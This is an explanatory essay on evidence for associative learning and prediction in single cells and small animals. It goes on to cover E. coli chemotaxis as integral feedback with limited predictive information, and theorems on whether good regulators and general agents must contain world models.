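Neither of Gelber's original control groups received bacteria, so her comparison cannot separate an association with the wire from an effect of feeding. A group given the same bacteria and the same number of wire dips, but at separate times, would help distinguish the two. Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber "convincingly demonstrated" Pavlovian conditioning. That seems too strong, but her critics did not show that she was wrong. The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn?* reports that the idea "still doesn't go down well" with some *Paramecium* biologists.

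### Shocks, electric fields and taps

In 1979 Todd Hennessey and colleagues paired a vibration with an electric shock and found that *Paramecium* came to avoid the vibration even without the shock. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes tone-and-shock training in ciliates, the group that includes *Paramecium*, that lasted at least 24 hours. The cells lost the response when the tone came without the shock and regained it when the experimenters paired the two again. They could apparently also tell a 300-hertz tone from a 500-hertz one.

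Reviewers disagree about the controls in the 1979 study. Fernando and colleagues say that it did not rule out sensitization or pseudo-conditioning. Gershman and colleagues say that it included Rescorla's random control, and that cells in this condition did not learn. If Gershman and colleagues are right, the study is better evidence than Gelber's. But other experiments with shock or heat gave inconsistent results, and Fernando and colleagues wanted the 1979 study repeated.

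Much newer evidence comes from amoebae, which crawl by pushing out parts of the cell. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*, De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) tested whether amoebae could learn to associate an electric field with a peptide, a small molecule that bacteria release, which served as the sign of food. All 50 untrained *Amoeba proteus* exposed to the field moved towards its negative pole. Of another 50 exposed only to the peptide, 86% moved towards it.

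The researchers then put the peptide at the positive pole and switched on the field, so that the two stimuli drew the amoebae in opposite directions. Of 180 amoebae, 53% moved towards the peptide. The team moved 85 of these to a clean dish for five minutes and then to a fresh chamber with the field but no peptide. There, 82% went to the positive pole, which no untrained amoeba had done. When the researchers later reversed the field for 50 of the cells, 58% followed the positive pole to the other side, so these cells were not just continuing in the same direction.

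In *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*, Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues (2021) extended the work to three species and more than 2,000 cells. They report that 78% of the trained cells acquired the new response, which lasted about 40 minutes on average.

In both studies, the researchers tested for conditioning in cells that had gone to the positive pole during training. Those cells might have differed from the rest before training began. When De la Fuente and colleagues retested cells that had gone to the negative pole, the cells went there again. This could reflect either a failure to learn or a lasting difference between cells. Carrasco-Pujante and colleagues mention that some populations go to the positive pole without any training, and recommend a five-minute check beforehand.

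Such differences are unlikely to explain the whole effect. In the 2019 study, about 43% of all trained cells (82% of 53%) showed it, compared with none of the 50 untrained cells. But the cells might have changed without learning an association. Meeting the peptide might alter how an amoeba responds to any electric field, much as a shock can make an animal jumpy. If the cells did learn an association, amoebae that meet the peptide and the field at separate times should keep going to the negative pole. Randomly assigning cells to paired or separate exposure, and then testing all of them, would also remove the selection problem.

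The latest test uses *Stentor*. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes a preprint in which Gershman and colleagues gave cells a weak tap and, one second later, a strong one, repeating the pair every 45 seconds. The weak tap caused only modest contraction at first. Over the first ten or so pairs, the cells contracted more readily at the weak tap, and then the response gradually declined.

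The rise would fit the weak tap having become a warning of the strong one, but it would also fit sensitization, with habituation taking over later. Pla-Mauri and Solé's combined circuit produces the same rise and fall with a single kind of signal and no association. Telling the two explanations apart requires a comparison with cells that receive just as many weak and strong taps, but not in pairs. Refractor's account doesn't mention such a group, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right. Gershman told Refractor that earlier evidence from single cells was controversial, which is more cautious than what he and his colleagues concluded about Gelber's work in 2021.

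### A circuit that could store an association

Whatever these cells do, a single cell could in principle learn an association. Fernando and colleagues designed a gene circuit for this purpose. It has two signals, which one can think of as the smell of food (1) and the bell (2), and one output protein, p. Each signal has its own "weight" protein, w₁ or w₂, and can trigger the output only if enough of that protein is present. Slightly abbreviated, the equations are

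dp/dt = v_p · Σⱼ [wⱼ⁴/(K_w⁴ + wⱼ⁴)] · sⱼ − δ_p·p

dwⱼ/dt = v_w · [p²/(K_p² + p²)] · sⱼ − δ_w·wⱼ + εⱼ

sⱼ is high when signal j is present and low when it is absent. The v terms set the maximum rates of production, the K terms set how much protein it takes to have an effect, and the δ terms are rates of loss. The constant εⱼ is positive for w₁, which keeps some w₁ in the cell at all times, and zero for w₂, so at first the cell responds to the smell but not to the bell.

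The cell learns through the first term in the second equation, which makes w₂ only when the output and the bell are present together. At first the bell alone produces no output, so neither the bell nor the smell can lead the cell to make w₂ by itself. When the two come together, the smell triggers the output and w₂ builds up. Because w₂ breaks down slowly, the bell can then trigger the output by itself for some time.

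In the simulation, each signal lasted 20 minutes. More than eight hours after a single pairing, the bell alone still produced a full response. The association disappeared after about ten and a half hours. By then a real bacterium would have divided, and its daughters could have inherited some of the w₂, and so the association.

Fernando and colleagues say that the circuit also shows extinction, but it seems to forget differently from a dog. A dog stops responding after repeatedly hearing the bell without getting food. In these equations, each successful response to the bell alone produces more w₂, which should strengthen the association, so the circuit has no way to detect that the prediction has become false. It keeps the prediction for a while and loses it when the bell stays silent for too long.

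The circuit can also associate only the signals that its designers wired in. Fernando and colleagues reply that one input could respond to a class of stimuli, as a sense organ does. They proposed parts for building the circuit in *E. coli*, but their results come from a simulation. The simulation shows that a cell doesn't need synapses to store an association, but not whether such a circuit has ever evolved.

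### Worms, anemones and jellyfish

Evidence for associative learning is much better in animals with nervous systems, even very small ones. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and the usual laboratory form has 302 neurons. The review *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes how worms learn to associate odours, salt or temperature with food or its absence. For example, worms normally crawl towards isoamyl alcohol, but do so much less after smelling it while starving. Worms that have fed at a certain temperature tend to seek out that temperature later.

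In another experiment, worms explored a T-shaped maze with food in one arm for five trials. In five more trials without a food cue, normal worms tended to choose the arm that had held the food. Mutants that make too little dopamine, a signalling chemical, behaved normally during training but chose that arm significantly less often afterwards. The mutation therefore seems to affect what the worms retain rather than their ability to move through the maze.

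*Behavioral screening reveals a conserved residue in Y-Box RNA-binding protein* presents similar evidence for a different gene, *cey-1*. Normal worms learn to dislike diacetyl, an odour that usually attracts them, if they starve in its presence. Worms without a working *cey-1* gene learned this poorly, and returning the gene to the nervous system alone restored the learning.

Even well-known learning in *C. elegans* can be hard to reproduce. Tasnim, Liu and Jose (2025), in *Associative learning by C. elegans is variable*, exposed unfed worms to the odour butanone, which should have made them less attracted to it. In some trials the worms strongly avoided butanone, and in others they were more attracted to it than before. Unfed worms that had not smelled butanone were consistently attracted to it. Tasnim and colleagues could not explain the variation, and speculated that such learning may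 be rare in the wild, where conditions change much more than in a laboratory. So a failed replication of an experiment on single cells would not by itself show that the original result was false.

Sea anemones have no brain. Their neurons form a net that runs through the body. In an experiment on the starlet sea anemone, *Nematostella vectensis*, researchers repeatedly paired light with an electric shock. Afterwards, trained animals responded to light alone, but animals in the control groups did not. This makes sensitization and pseudo-conditioning unlikely explanations. It also suggests that associative learning, which some theorists treat as a threshold for minds, does not need a centralized nervous system.

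The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* also has no central brain, but it has 24 eyes and hunts among mangrove roots. Low contrast makes a root look further away than it is. In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues put jellyfish in a round tank with faint grey stripes on the wall. At first the animals bumped into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes they kept about 50% further from it, touched it half as often, and made about four times as many successful turns to avoid it.

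The researchers then tested an isolated rhopalium, one of the four small structures that each carry eyes and about a thousand neurons. At first it did not respond to low-contrast moving bars. After the researchers paired the bars with weak electrical pulses that imitated a collision, it began to send the signals that make a jellyfish turn. The learning can therefore take place within a single rhopalium.

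A jellyfish that learns to associate a faint stripe with a bump has acquired a prediction during its own life, which *E. coli* has not been shown to do. But the prediction may simply be that a collision follows the sight of the stripe, and turning away may be a built-in response to expected collisions. In that case, the jellyfish need not work out what would happen if it turned or if it swam on.

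### Can worms inherit what their parents learned?

Offspring don't usually inherit the predictions their parents learned. In 2019 Coleen Murphy's laboratory at Princeton reported an exception in *C. elegans*. Worms are at first attracted to *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can kill them, but avoid it after spending a day on it. The team found that the next four generations also avoided the bacterium without ever having encountered it, and that the fifth was attracted to it again.

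The team later traced the effect to a small RNA molecule, P11, that the bacterium makes. Worms that ate harmless bacteria engineered to produce P11 also came to avoid *Pseudomonas*, and so did their descendants. Because worms can acquire the avoidance without becoming ill, it is doubtful that they are passing on an association between an odour and sickness. They may instead have an evolved response to P11 that lasts for several generations.

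Craig Hunter's laboratory at Harvard reported in 2025 that it could not reliably reproduce the inheritance. Trained worms and their offspring avoided the bacterium, but the grandchildren did not. The offspring's avoidance may not have been inherited, because they were already developing inside their mothers during training and the bacteria could have affected them directly.

In the same year, Andrés Vidal-Gadea's group at Illinois State University reported a successful replication. The group used the Princeton protocol and found avoidance in the trained worms, their offspring and their grandchildren, but did not test for it in the fourth generation.

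The dispute is partly about method. In the usual test, worms choose between a patch of *Pseudomonas* and a patch of harmless bacteria, and sodium azide paralyses them at the first patch they reach. Murphy's group argues that without the azide, worms can change their preference during the test, and that differences in how laboratories grow the bacteria also matter. An effect that depends on such details could still be real, but it would be less likely to protect worms in the soil. One independent attempt to replicate the effect succeeded and one failed, so inheritance as far as the grandchildren is plausible but not settled. The claim of four generations needs confirmation by an independent laboratory.

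## How bacteria steer, and how little prediction it takes

*Stentor* and *Physarum* take minutes to days to habituate, but *E. coli* finds food with a memory that lasts only seconds. It does this by chemotaxis, which is movement up or down a chemical gradient. Biologists know the molecules involved and have measured how much information they carry, so chemotaxis is a good case for studying how little prediction a useful behaviour needs.

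### Runs and tumbles

*A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) describes how *E. coli* swims by rotating about six thin, helical flagella. When the motors that drive them turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell along a gently curved path, called a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the flagella work independently and the cell tumbles in place for about a tenth of a second, then starts a new run in a roughly random direction.

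In 1972 Howard Berg and D. A. Brown built a microscope that automatically followed single cells. Lecuit, in *Cellular Motility*, reproduces one of their tracks, in which a cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at about 21 micrometres a second. According to BioNumbers' *Run-twiddle analysis of mutants swimming in a homogeneous, isotropic medium*, Berg and Brown found that behaviour differed between strains and environments mainly in how long the runs lasted.

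The cell steers by changing the length of its runs. In a gradient of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, runs towards higher concentrations last longer than usual. Runs towards lower concentrations are no shorter than usual, so Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist". Each new direction is still close to random, but over many runs the cell drifts up the gradient, at about 8% of its swimming speed in Berg's simulations.

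*E. coli* compares the concentration of a chemical now with the concentration a moment ago. A cell could in principle compare the concentrations at its two ends instead, but *E. coli* is only about a micrometre wide. Macnab and Koshland (1972) calculated that random fluctuations in the number of molecules could be much larger than the difference it would need to detect. Berg adds that a swimming cell always absorbs more molecules at the front, so every direction would seem like an improvement.

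### From receptor to motor

The attractant binds to receptors that span the cell membrane. Inside the cell, the receptors control an enzyme called CheA, which passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. *Estimating cellular parameters through optimization procedures* explains that CheY with a phosphate attached binds to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which causes a tumble. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate. When attractant binds, CheA becomes less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the run tends to continue.

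With only these parts, a cell in a rich patch would keep making long runs and soon swim out of it. A slower reaction prevents this. The enzyme CheR attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again. CheB removes the tags. After the concentration rises, methylation gradually increases until tumbling returns to its usual rate. Until then, the methylation level reflects the concentration of a few seconds earlier.

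Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, measured how far back this memory reaches. They fixed cells to glass by a single flagellum, so that the motor turned the cell body, and gave them brief pulses of attractant. The motor turned counterclockwise more often than usual for about a second after a pulse, then less often than usual for the next three seconds. The increase and the decrease were equal in total size.

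The cell gives the past second a positive weight and the three seconds before it an equal negative weight. If the concentration averaged 11 units over the past second and 10 over the previous three, the run tends to continue. If the concentration stayed constant, whether at 11 or 1,000, the weights cancel. Mutants without CheR and CheB still responded to the past second but did not compare it with the earlier ones, which is good evidence that methylation provides the memory.

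Berg explains that a much longer memory would not help because it would span several tumbles, and much of it would come from directions in which the cell is no longer swimming. Longer runs would not solve the problem, because collisions with water molecules can turn a cell by as much as 90° within ten seconds. With a much shorter memory, the cell would detect too few molecules to tell a real change from chance.

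### How tumbling returns to its baseline

A short model shows why tumbling returns to the same rate at any constant concentration. Let a be the activity of CheA, m the methylation level and c the attractant signal, which over a wide range is roughly the logarithm of the concentration. For small changes,

a = αm − βc + constant

dm/dt = r − b·a

The second equation is a simplified version of a mechanism that Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed. CheR adds methyl groups at a steady rate r, whatever the receptors are doing. CheB removes them only from active receptors, so the rate of removal is proportional to a. Methylation stops changing only when the two rates are equal, which gives

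a* = r/b

This result does not depend on the signal c. At any constant concentration within the system's range, CheA activity returns to a*, and tumbling returns to its usual rate.

The second equation can be written as dm/dt = −b(a − a*), so m adds up all the past differences between a and its baseline. Engineers call this integral feedback. An integral correction keeps growing until the error is gone, whereas a correction proportional to the present error weakens as the error shrinks and usually leaves some of it in place. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* credits Yi and colleagues with showing, in 2000, that integral feedback explains adaptation in chemotaxis. Some control theorists would add that such a loop must contain an internal model of the constant signal it cancels.

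The mechanism doesn't depend on exact amounts of each protein. A cell with twice as much CheR would have a higher baseline, but its activity would still return to that baseline after each change. In 1999 Alon, Surette and colleagues tested this by varying the amounts of the chemotaxis proteins in *E. coli*. This strongly affected the baseline and the time the cells took to adapt, but not how precisely their activity returned to the baseline.

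The same loop makes the cell sensitive to change. Combining the two equations gives

da/dt = −(a − a*)/T − β·dc/dt, where T = 1/(αb)

If c rises steadily, a settles at a* − βT·dc/dt. CheA is then less active than usual, more so the faster c rises, and the runs are longer. A cell that responds to changes has to stop responding once they are over, so *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* treats adaptation as a consequence of how the cell senses change over time.

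### Information about the future

Extending a run helps only if the concentration will go on rising, but the cell's molecules can reflect only what has already happened. Predictive information measures how much they nevertheless reveal about what comes next. It is the mutual information between the cell's present state, x, and the signal s at a later time:

I(x; s) = Σ p(x, s) log₂ [p(x, s) / (p(x)·p(s))]

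The sum runs over every combination of present state and future signal. The result is how much knowing x reduces uncertainty about s on average, measured in bits. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and one bit is enough to settle a fifty-fifty question. If both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.5 gives about 0.2 bits. This statistical relation can exist whether or not anything in the cell uses it.

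Becker, Mugler and ten Wolde (2015), in *Optimal Prediction by Cellular Signaling Networks*, simulated chemotaxis in bacteria with the measured response of *E. coli*, and with faster and slower versions of it, at two levels of noise. Bacteria climbed the gradient faster when their state carried more information about the coming change in concentration. Information about the coming concentration itself predicted their speed poorly. The comparison covers only three responses, but the result fits a mechanism that discards the absolute concentration.

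Tjalma, Galstyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction*, explain when a cell does best to discard the present concentration. If a cell usually swam near a peak, a high concentration would be a sign that a fall was coming, so the present level would be worth remembering. But *E. coli* can respond across a range of concentrations far wider than the change it meets during one run, so the present level is almost no help in predicting whether the concentration will next rise or fall. Storing it would give the cell more information about the past without improving its predictions.

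A cell needs proteins and energy to collect useful information. In the model that Tjalma and colleagues use, the present rate of change contains all the information the past can provide about the coming change, so the ideal cell would measure that rate instantly. But the response to a steady rise is βT·dc/dt, where T is the memory time. As T approaches zero, so does the response, and random noise in the later reactions would mask it. A longer memory gives a stronger response but mixes in older changes, which are less predictive. The best memory time is a compromise between a recent measurement and a reliable one. More proteins would reduce the noise, so the best memory time would be shorter.

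Tjalma and colleagues calculate that the real cell, with a memory time of about ten seconds and about 10,000 receptor and messenger molecules, is close to the best design for shallow gradients, in which the concentration rises by up to about 22% per millimetre. In steeper gradients, the cell stores more information about the past than the best design would, yet predicts less. They conclude, plausibly, that evolution has tuned the system to shallow gradients, but they acknowledge that nobody knows which signals *E. coli* meets in nature. They also leave open whether maximizing predictive information is the same as maximizing performance.

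### How much information a cell acquires

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured the information directly. They tracked swimming cells to find out what changes in concentration a cell meets. In other cells, fixed in place, they used fluorescent labels to measure how strongly CheA responded to small changes and how much its activity fluctuated when nothing changed. CheA took about ten seconds to adapt, longer than the four-second memory in the pulse experiments. They then calculated how much CheA's activity reveals about the current rate of change:

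information rate = 0.22·g² bits per second

Here g is the steepness of the gradient per millimetre. If the concentration rises by about 10% per millimetre, g is 0.1 and the cell acquires about 0.002 bits per second. At about 50% per millimetre, it acquires about 0.035 bits per second. A cell would need about one bit per second to determine before every tumble whether it was swimming up or down the gradient. For comparison, someone who predicts coin tosses correctly 56% of the time has about a hundredth of a bit of information about each toss.

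Such a small advantage is enough because the cell uses it over and over. Mattingly and colleagues proved that the highest possible drift speed is proportional to the square root of the information rate. At a hundredth of a bit per second, a cell could climb at about 6% of its swimming speed. They found that real *E. coli* cells drifted at about 66% of the maximum speed possible with the information that CheA provided.

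In 1977 Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria sense gradients about as well as physics allows, given that molecules reach the cell at random times. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues calculated how much information those arrivals contain and compared it with new measurements of CheA. CheA captured at most about 1% of that information in shallow gradients and about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered. Most of the noise came from the cell's own signalling, not from the arrival of molecules.

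The study appeared in *Nature Physics* in 2026. In a commentary on it, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, Endres (2026) notes that a simulated cell using all the arrival information climbed a few times faster than a realistic one. It is unclear why selection hasn't closed this gap. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that a more accurate sensor may take too much energy or protein, or that working across a wide range of concentrations may limit accuracy. Laboratory strains may also have had little need for accuracy, since researchers have selected them in steep gradients. If some individual cells or mutants come closer to the physical limit, the chemistry itself cannot be what keeps other cells from doing so.

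Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, argues that losing information doesn't necessarily make a cell navigate poorly. Noise makes some of a bacterium's runs too long and others too short. Because the runs are in random directions, these errors cancel on average in shallow gradients, and in his model the average drift doesn't depend on the noise. Larger cells, such as the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, appear to estimate the gradient's direction from differences across their bodies, so an error sends them the wrong way.

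This explains how a noisy cell can still make progress. But the model holds the strength of the cell's response fixed. A less noisy cell could probably respond more strongly to the same signal, which may be why the idealized cell in the simulations climbs faster.

### What the cell never represents

The change in concentration that a swimming cell meets has two sources:

total change = change at a fixed point + (speed along the gradient × steepness)

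The receptors respond only to the total change in concentration. Berg describes a 1974 experiment in which he and Brown used an enzyme to produce attractant throughout the liquid. The concentration rose everywhere at once, so no direction was better than any other, yet the cells made longer runs in every direction. A cell that represented where the attractant was coming from would have had no reason to lengthen its runs.

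The same confusion can arise in nature. *Migration and accumulation of bacteria with chemotaxis and chemokinesis* considers a single release of attractant. As the attractant spreads out, its concentration at the source falls, so a cell swimming towards the source may detect a smaller rise than the gradient alone would produce, or even a fall.

The cell also has no information about directions it hasn't tried. When a tumble begins, its methylation level and CheA activity are the same whichever way it will point next. It turns at random, and its receptors then register the result.

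The cell has one signal, CheA activity, and no separate estimate of what a tumble would bring. Selection has built in the rule that low activity means fewer tumbles. Low activity indicates that the concentration will probably keep rising if the cell keeps swimming, and a tumble would probably end that rise, so one could argue that the cell predicts the outcome of one action. This is the closest that chemotaxis comes to action-conditional prediction.

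The cell can use its prediction only to follow this rule, whether or not doing so counts as pursuing a goal. In the 2021 experiments, *E. coli* cells swam towards higher concentrations of α-methyl-aspartate, a chemical relative of aspartate, even though they cannot use it as food.

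## When a system contains a model of its world

On the AXRP podcast, Wentworth remarked that biologists speak of *E. coli* collecting information, maintaining an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions, while the equations they write for it describe simple dynamical systems. AI researchers use "world model" just as loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the term covers video generators, learned simulators and sometimes even rules for choosing actions.

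Someone who attributes a model to a cell could be making any of three claims:

- Correlation: some part of the cell varies with some part of its environment.
- Event prediction: that part also carries information about what will happen next.
- Action-conditional prediction: the cell contains information about what would happen next under each action open to it.

A barometer's reading, for example, correlates with air pressure, and because pressure usually falls before rain, it also helps predict rain. But a farmer deciding whether to cut hay also needs to know how rain would affect cut hay and standing grass, and the barometer provides no information about either.

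Correlation often brings a little event prediction with it. Anything that tracks a slowly changing condition also carries information about that condition a moment later. Event prediction is a more interesting claim when the structure changes before the condition does, as in some of the gene networks here:

| Structure | Correlates with | Helps to predict | Separates the results of different actions? |
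|---|---|---|---|
| FNR, the oxygen-sensing protein in *E. coli* | Oxygen now | Oxygen a moment later, because levels persist | No |
| Respiration genes that respond to warming | Temperature | Loss of oxygen, if the gut explanation is right | No |
| Maltose genes that respond to lactose | Lactose | Arrival of maltose, if the gut explanation is right | No |
| Helper proteins in the simulated networks of Tagkopoulos and colleagues | Recent signals | When food will arrive | No |

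These networks therefore have an "internal model" if the term means that their internal states correlate with conditions outside the cell, and most of them arguably have one if it means that they predict events. None of them has a known state that represents what would happen if the cell responded differently.

### The good regulator theorem

Biologists could have overlooked such a state. They wouldn't need to search for it if there were a proof that anything that copes well with its environment must contain a model. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seemed to provide such a proof.

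In their setting, a system is in some state S and a regulator takes some action R. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z. For an egg incubator, S might be a cold, mild or hot room, R might be heating, cooling or neither, and Z would be the temperature of the eggs. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

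Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that minimizes H(Z) takes one definite action in each state of the system.

In their proof, Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that, in the same state, sometimes heats and sometimes cools, with different outcomes. This regulator is not optimal, because it could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. In any one state, an optimal regulator can therefore mix only actions that lead to the same outcome, and they treat that mixing as unnecessary complexity. Removing it leaves a mapping from states to actions. They call this mapping a model of the system and conclude that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must form models of its environment.

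The theorem covers anticipation as well as feedback. A cow's brain contains a centre that raises heat production when the blood cools. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its skin senses the cold, and its blood warms without cooling first. Conant and Ashby considered anticipation the better kind of regulation, because a regulator that responds only to errors can never keep the outcome perfectly constant.

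Most people mean much more by a model than a mapping from states to actions. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, suggests that the 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he has seen in mathematics. The proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't have to reconstruct it. A regulator that copied its input to its output would count as a model, and so would one that took the same action in every state. Low entropy also doesn't mean a good outcome, since an incubator that always froze the eggs would have zero entropy.

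The theorem therefore guarantees at most a correlation between the system's state and the regulator's action. It doesn't cover the future or the results of other actions. Conant and Ashby note that a needlessly complex regulator can be optimal without being a model, even in their sense of the word.

The title's claim still circulates despite these qualifications. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) repeats that every good regulator must contain a model, and accepts that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature. It argues only that such a model is not enough for consciousness or genuine agency.

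### Repairing the theorem

Wentworth's own repair requires the regulator to store information. The regulator receives some data early, before later data determine which of many tasks it faces, and it must keep what it needs in as little memory as possible.

Suppose the farmer hears a forecast in the morning. If her only task is cutting hay, which is worth doing only when the chance of rain is below 20%, she just needs to remember whether the chance was above or below 20%. If she might face any of a hundred tasks, each with a different threshold, she has to remember the chance itself, at least roughly.

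Wentworth proves an exact version of this. The tasks must be varied enough that any two probability distributions over the system's states call for different actions in at least one task. The smallest memory that allows optimal decisions is then equivalent to the probability distribution over states given the early data. This is a model in a fuller sense, because it holds information for tasks the regulator may never face.

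In chemotaxis, the cell uses its memory of past concentrations for only one decision, whether to tumble, so it can discard any information that decision doesn't require.

Other repairs change different parts of the theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows the outcome to be partly random. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that could reproduce the outcome. It counts a regulator as good if the outcome is more compressible with the regulator than without it.

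Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that covers every good regulator, but their model belongs partly to the observer. Let x be the agent's state and y the state of its environment. The observer decides which combinations (x, y) count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set V of good combinations that it and its environment never leave once they are in it. When the agent is in state x, the observer can then attribute to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states

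ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in V}

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 21 °C and turns the heater on only below 20 °C. An observer can interpret "heater on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 20 °C. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent's beliefs, defined this way, change as a careful reasoner's would as the agent acts and senses, except that the agent may forget some of what it could have known.

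The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial. They put a detective, whose state changes with every clue, at the other extreme. They don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, which one would need to place a bacterium between the two. They also stress that another observer could attribute different goals and beliefs to the same system.

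### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more specific result, the internal model principle. Wonham (2018) states informally in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* that a good controller incorporates a model of whatever process generates the signals it has to track.

*Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) gives a version for systems that adapt. If a system returns to its baseline after any disturbance of a certain class, it must contain a subsystem that responds to the error and can generate the disturbances in that class when the error is zero. Francis and Wonham proved this for linear systems in the mid-1970s.

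Chemotaxis satisfies the principle in a simple way. In the equation for the methylation level, dm/dt = −b(a − a*), the error is the gap between CheA's activity, a, and its baseline, a*. When the error is zero, the equation becomes dm/dt = 0. Its solutions are constants, which match the constant concentrations the cell adapts to. The value of m records the concentration the cell has adapted to, and the "model" is the assumption that this concentration won't change.

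That assumption is wrong whenever the cell is climbing a gradient, but the error helps the cell climb, because CheA activity stays below its baseline during a steady rise and the runs stay long. To adapt fully to steady rises as well, the cell would need a subsystem that could generate them, such as one obeying d²x/dt² = 0. A cell with this better model would return to its usual tumbling rate partway through a long climb, and would climb less well. Similarly, a feedback loop that cancelled a daily rhythm would need a component that could oscillate with a 24-hour period.

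The model need not be a separate part of the cell. Some circuits adapt without any obvious feedback. In these circuits, an input raises the output directly and lowers it by another route. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* shows that a change of variables can rewrite such a circuit as integral feedback. The variable that serves as the model in the rewritten circuit may combine the amounts of several molecules.

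A system could also stay at its baseline by ignoring its input. *Adaptation and regulation with signal detection implies internal model* includes a condition in its title, that the system detects the signal, which would exclude this case.

For chemotaxis, the internal model principle therefore establishes a correlation and a very crude event prediction, that the concentration will stay the same. It doesn't support action-conditional prediction, because the equation for m has no term for the cell's actions.

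### How an agent's choices can reveal a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment responds to each action.

They describe the environment by its transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities never change, and the agent always sees which state it is in. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities with a limited error.

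The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to complete a series of repairs in order or to find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The agent is a goal-conditioned agent, meaning a rule that takes any goal, together with what has happened so far, and returns an action. Its failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

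chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

This must hold for every goal up to depth n. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The definition concerns only competence, so the agent may have any internal design and training history.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that a robot can push a stuck door, which opens with a probability P that an investigator wants to know. The investigator gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

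- Raise the left arm, then push the door 25 times and have it open at most k times.
- Raise the right arm, then push the door 25 times and have it open more than k times.

The robot has to return to the closed door between pushes, but it can't affect how often a push works, so it does best by choosing the likelier alternative. The arm it raises shows which one it chose. When k is small, the door will probably open more than k times, so the robot should raise its right arm. The investigator repeats the question with larger values of k until the robot raises its left arm instead. An optimal robot switches close to the median number of openings, which is within one of 25P, so dividing the value of k at the switch by 25 gives an estimate of P.

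If P is 0.5, an optimal robot switches at 12 or 13, and the estimate is 0.48 or 0.52. A less competent robot could switch earlier or later, but only up to a point. Beyond that, it would be choosing an alternative so unlikely that it exceeded its failure rate. From this limit, Richens and colleagues derive a bound on the error of the estimate, P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each push adds two subgoals, one for the attempt and one for its result, and raising an arm at the end adds one more. Twenty-five pushes and one raised arm therefore require a depth of 51. With P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 51, the bound is √(0.5/50), or 0.1. With δ = 0.75, the bound rises to 0.2, and the robot would need to handle goals of depth 201 to bring it back to 0.1. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it meets the definition for deep enough goals.

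The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound for an optimal agent at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so such an agent might treat the event as impossible.

An investigator can estimate all the transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result. The investigator doesn't need to look inside the agent, and the agent needs to be competent only at the goals the procedure uses.

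### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified procedure on simulated agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent had trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked well on average, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so none met the theorem's definition of competence.

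These agents had explicit world models, which they learned from experience and used to plan. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether choices reveal a model that is already there. It does not test the claim that an agent built and trained without an explicit model would come to encode one, so the evidence for that claim is the proof.

### Agents that look one step ahead

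The second theorem concerns agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach immediately after their first action. An investigator can learn from such an agent which action is best for each target. If it goes left when told to reach a certain room, going left must be at least as likely to succeed as going right, but the chances could be 90% and 10%, or 2% and 1%.

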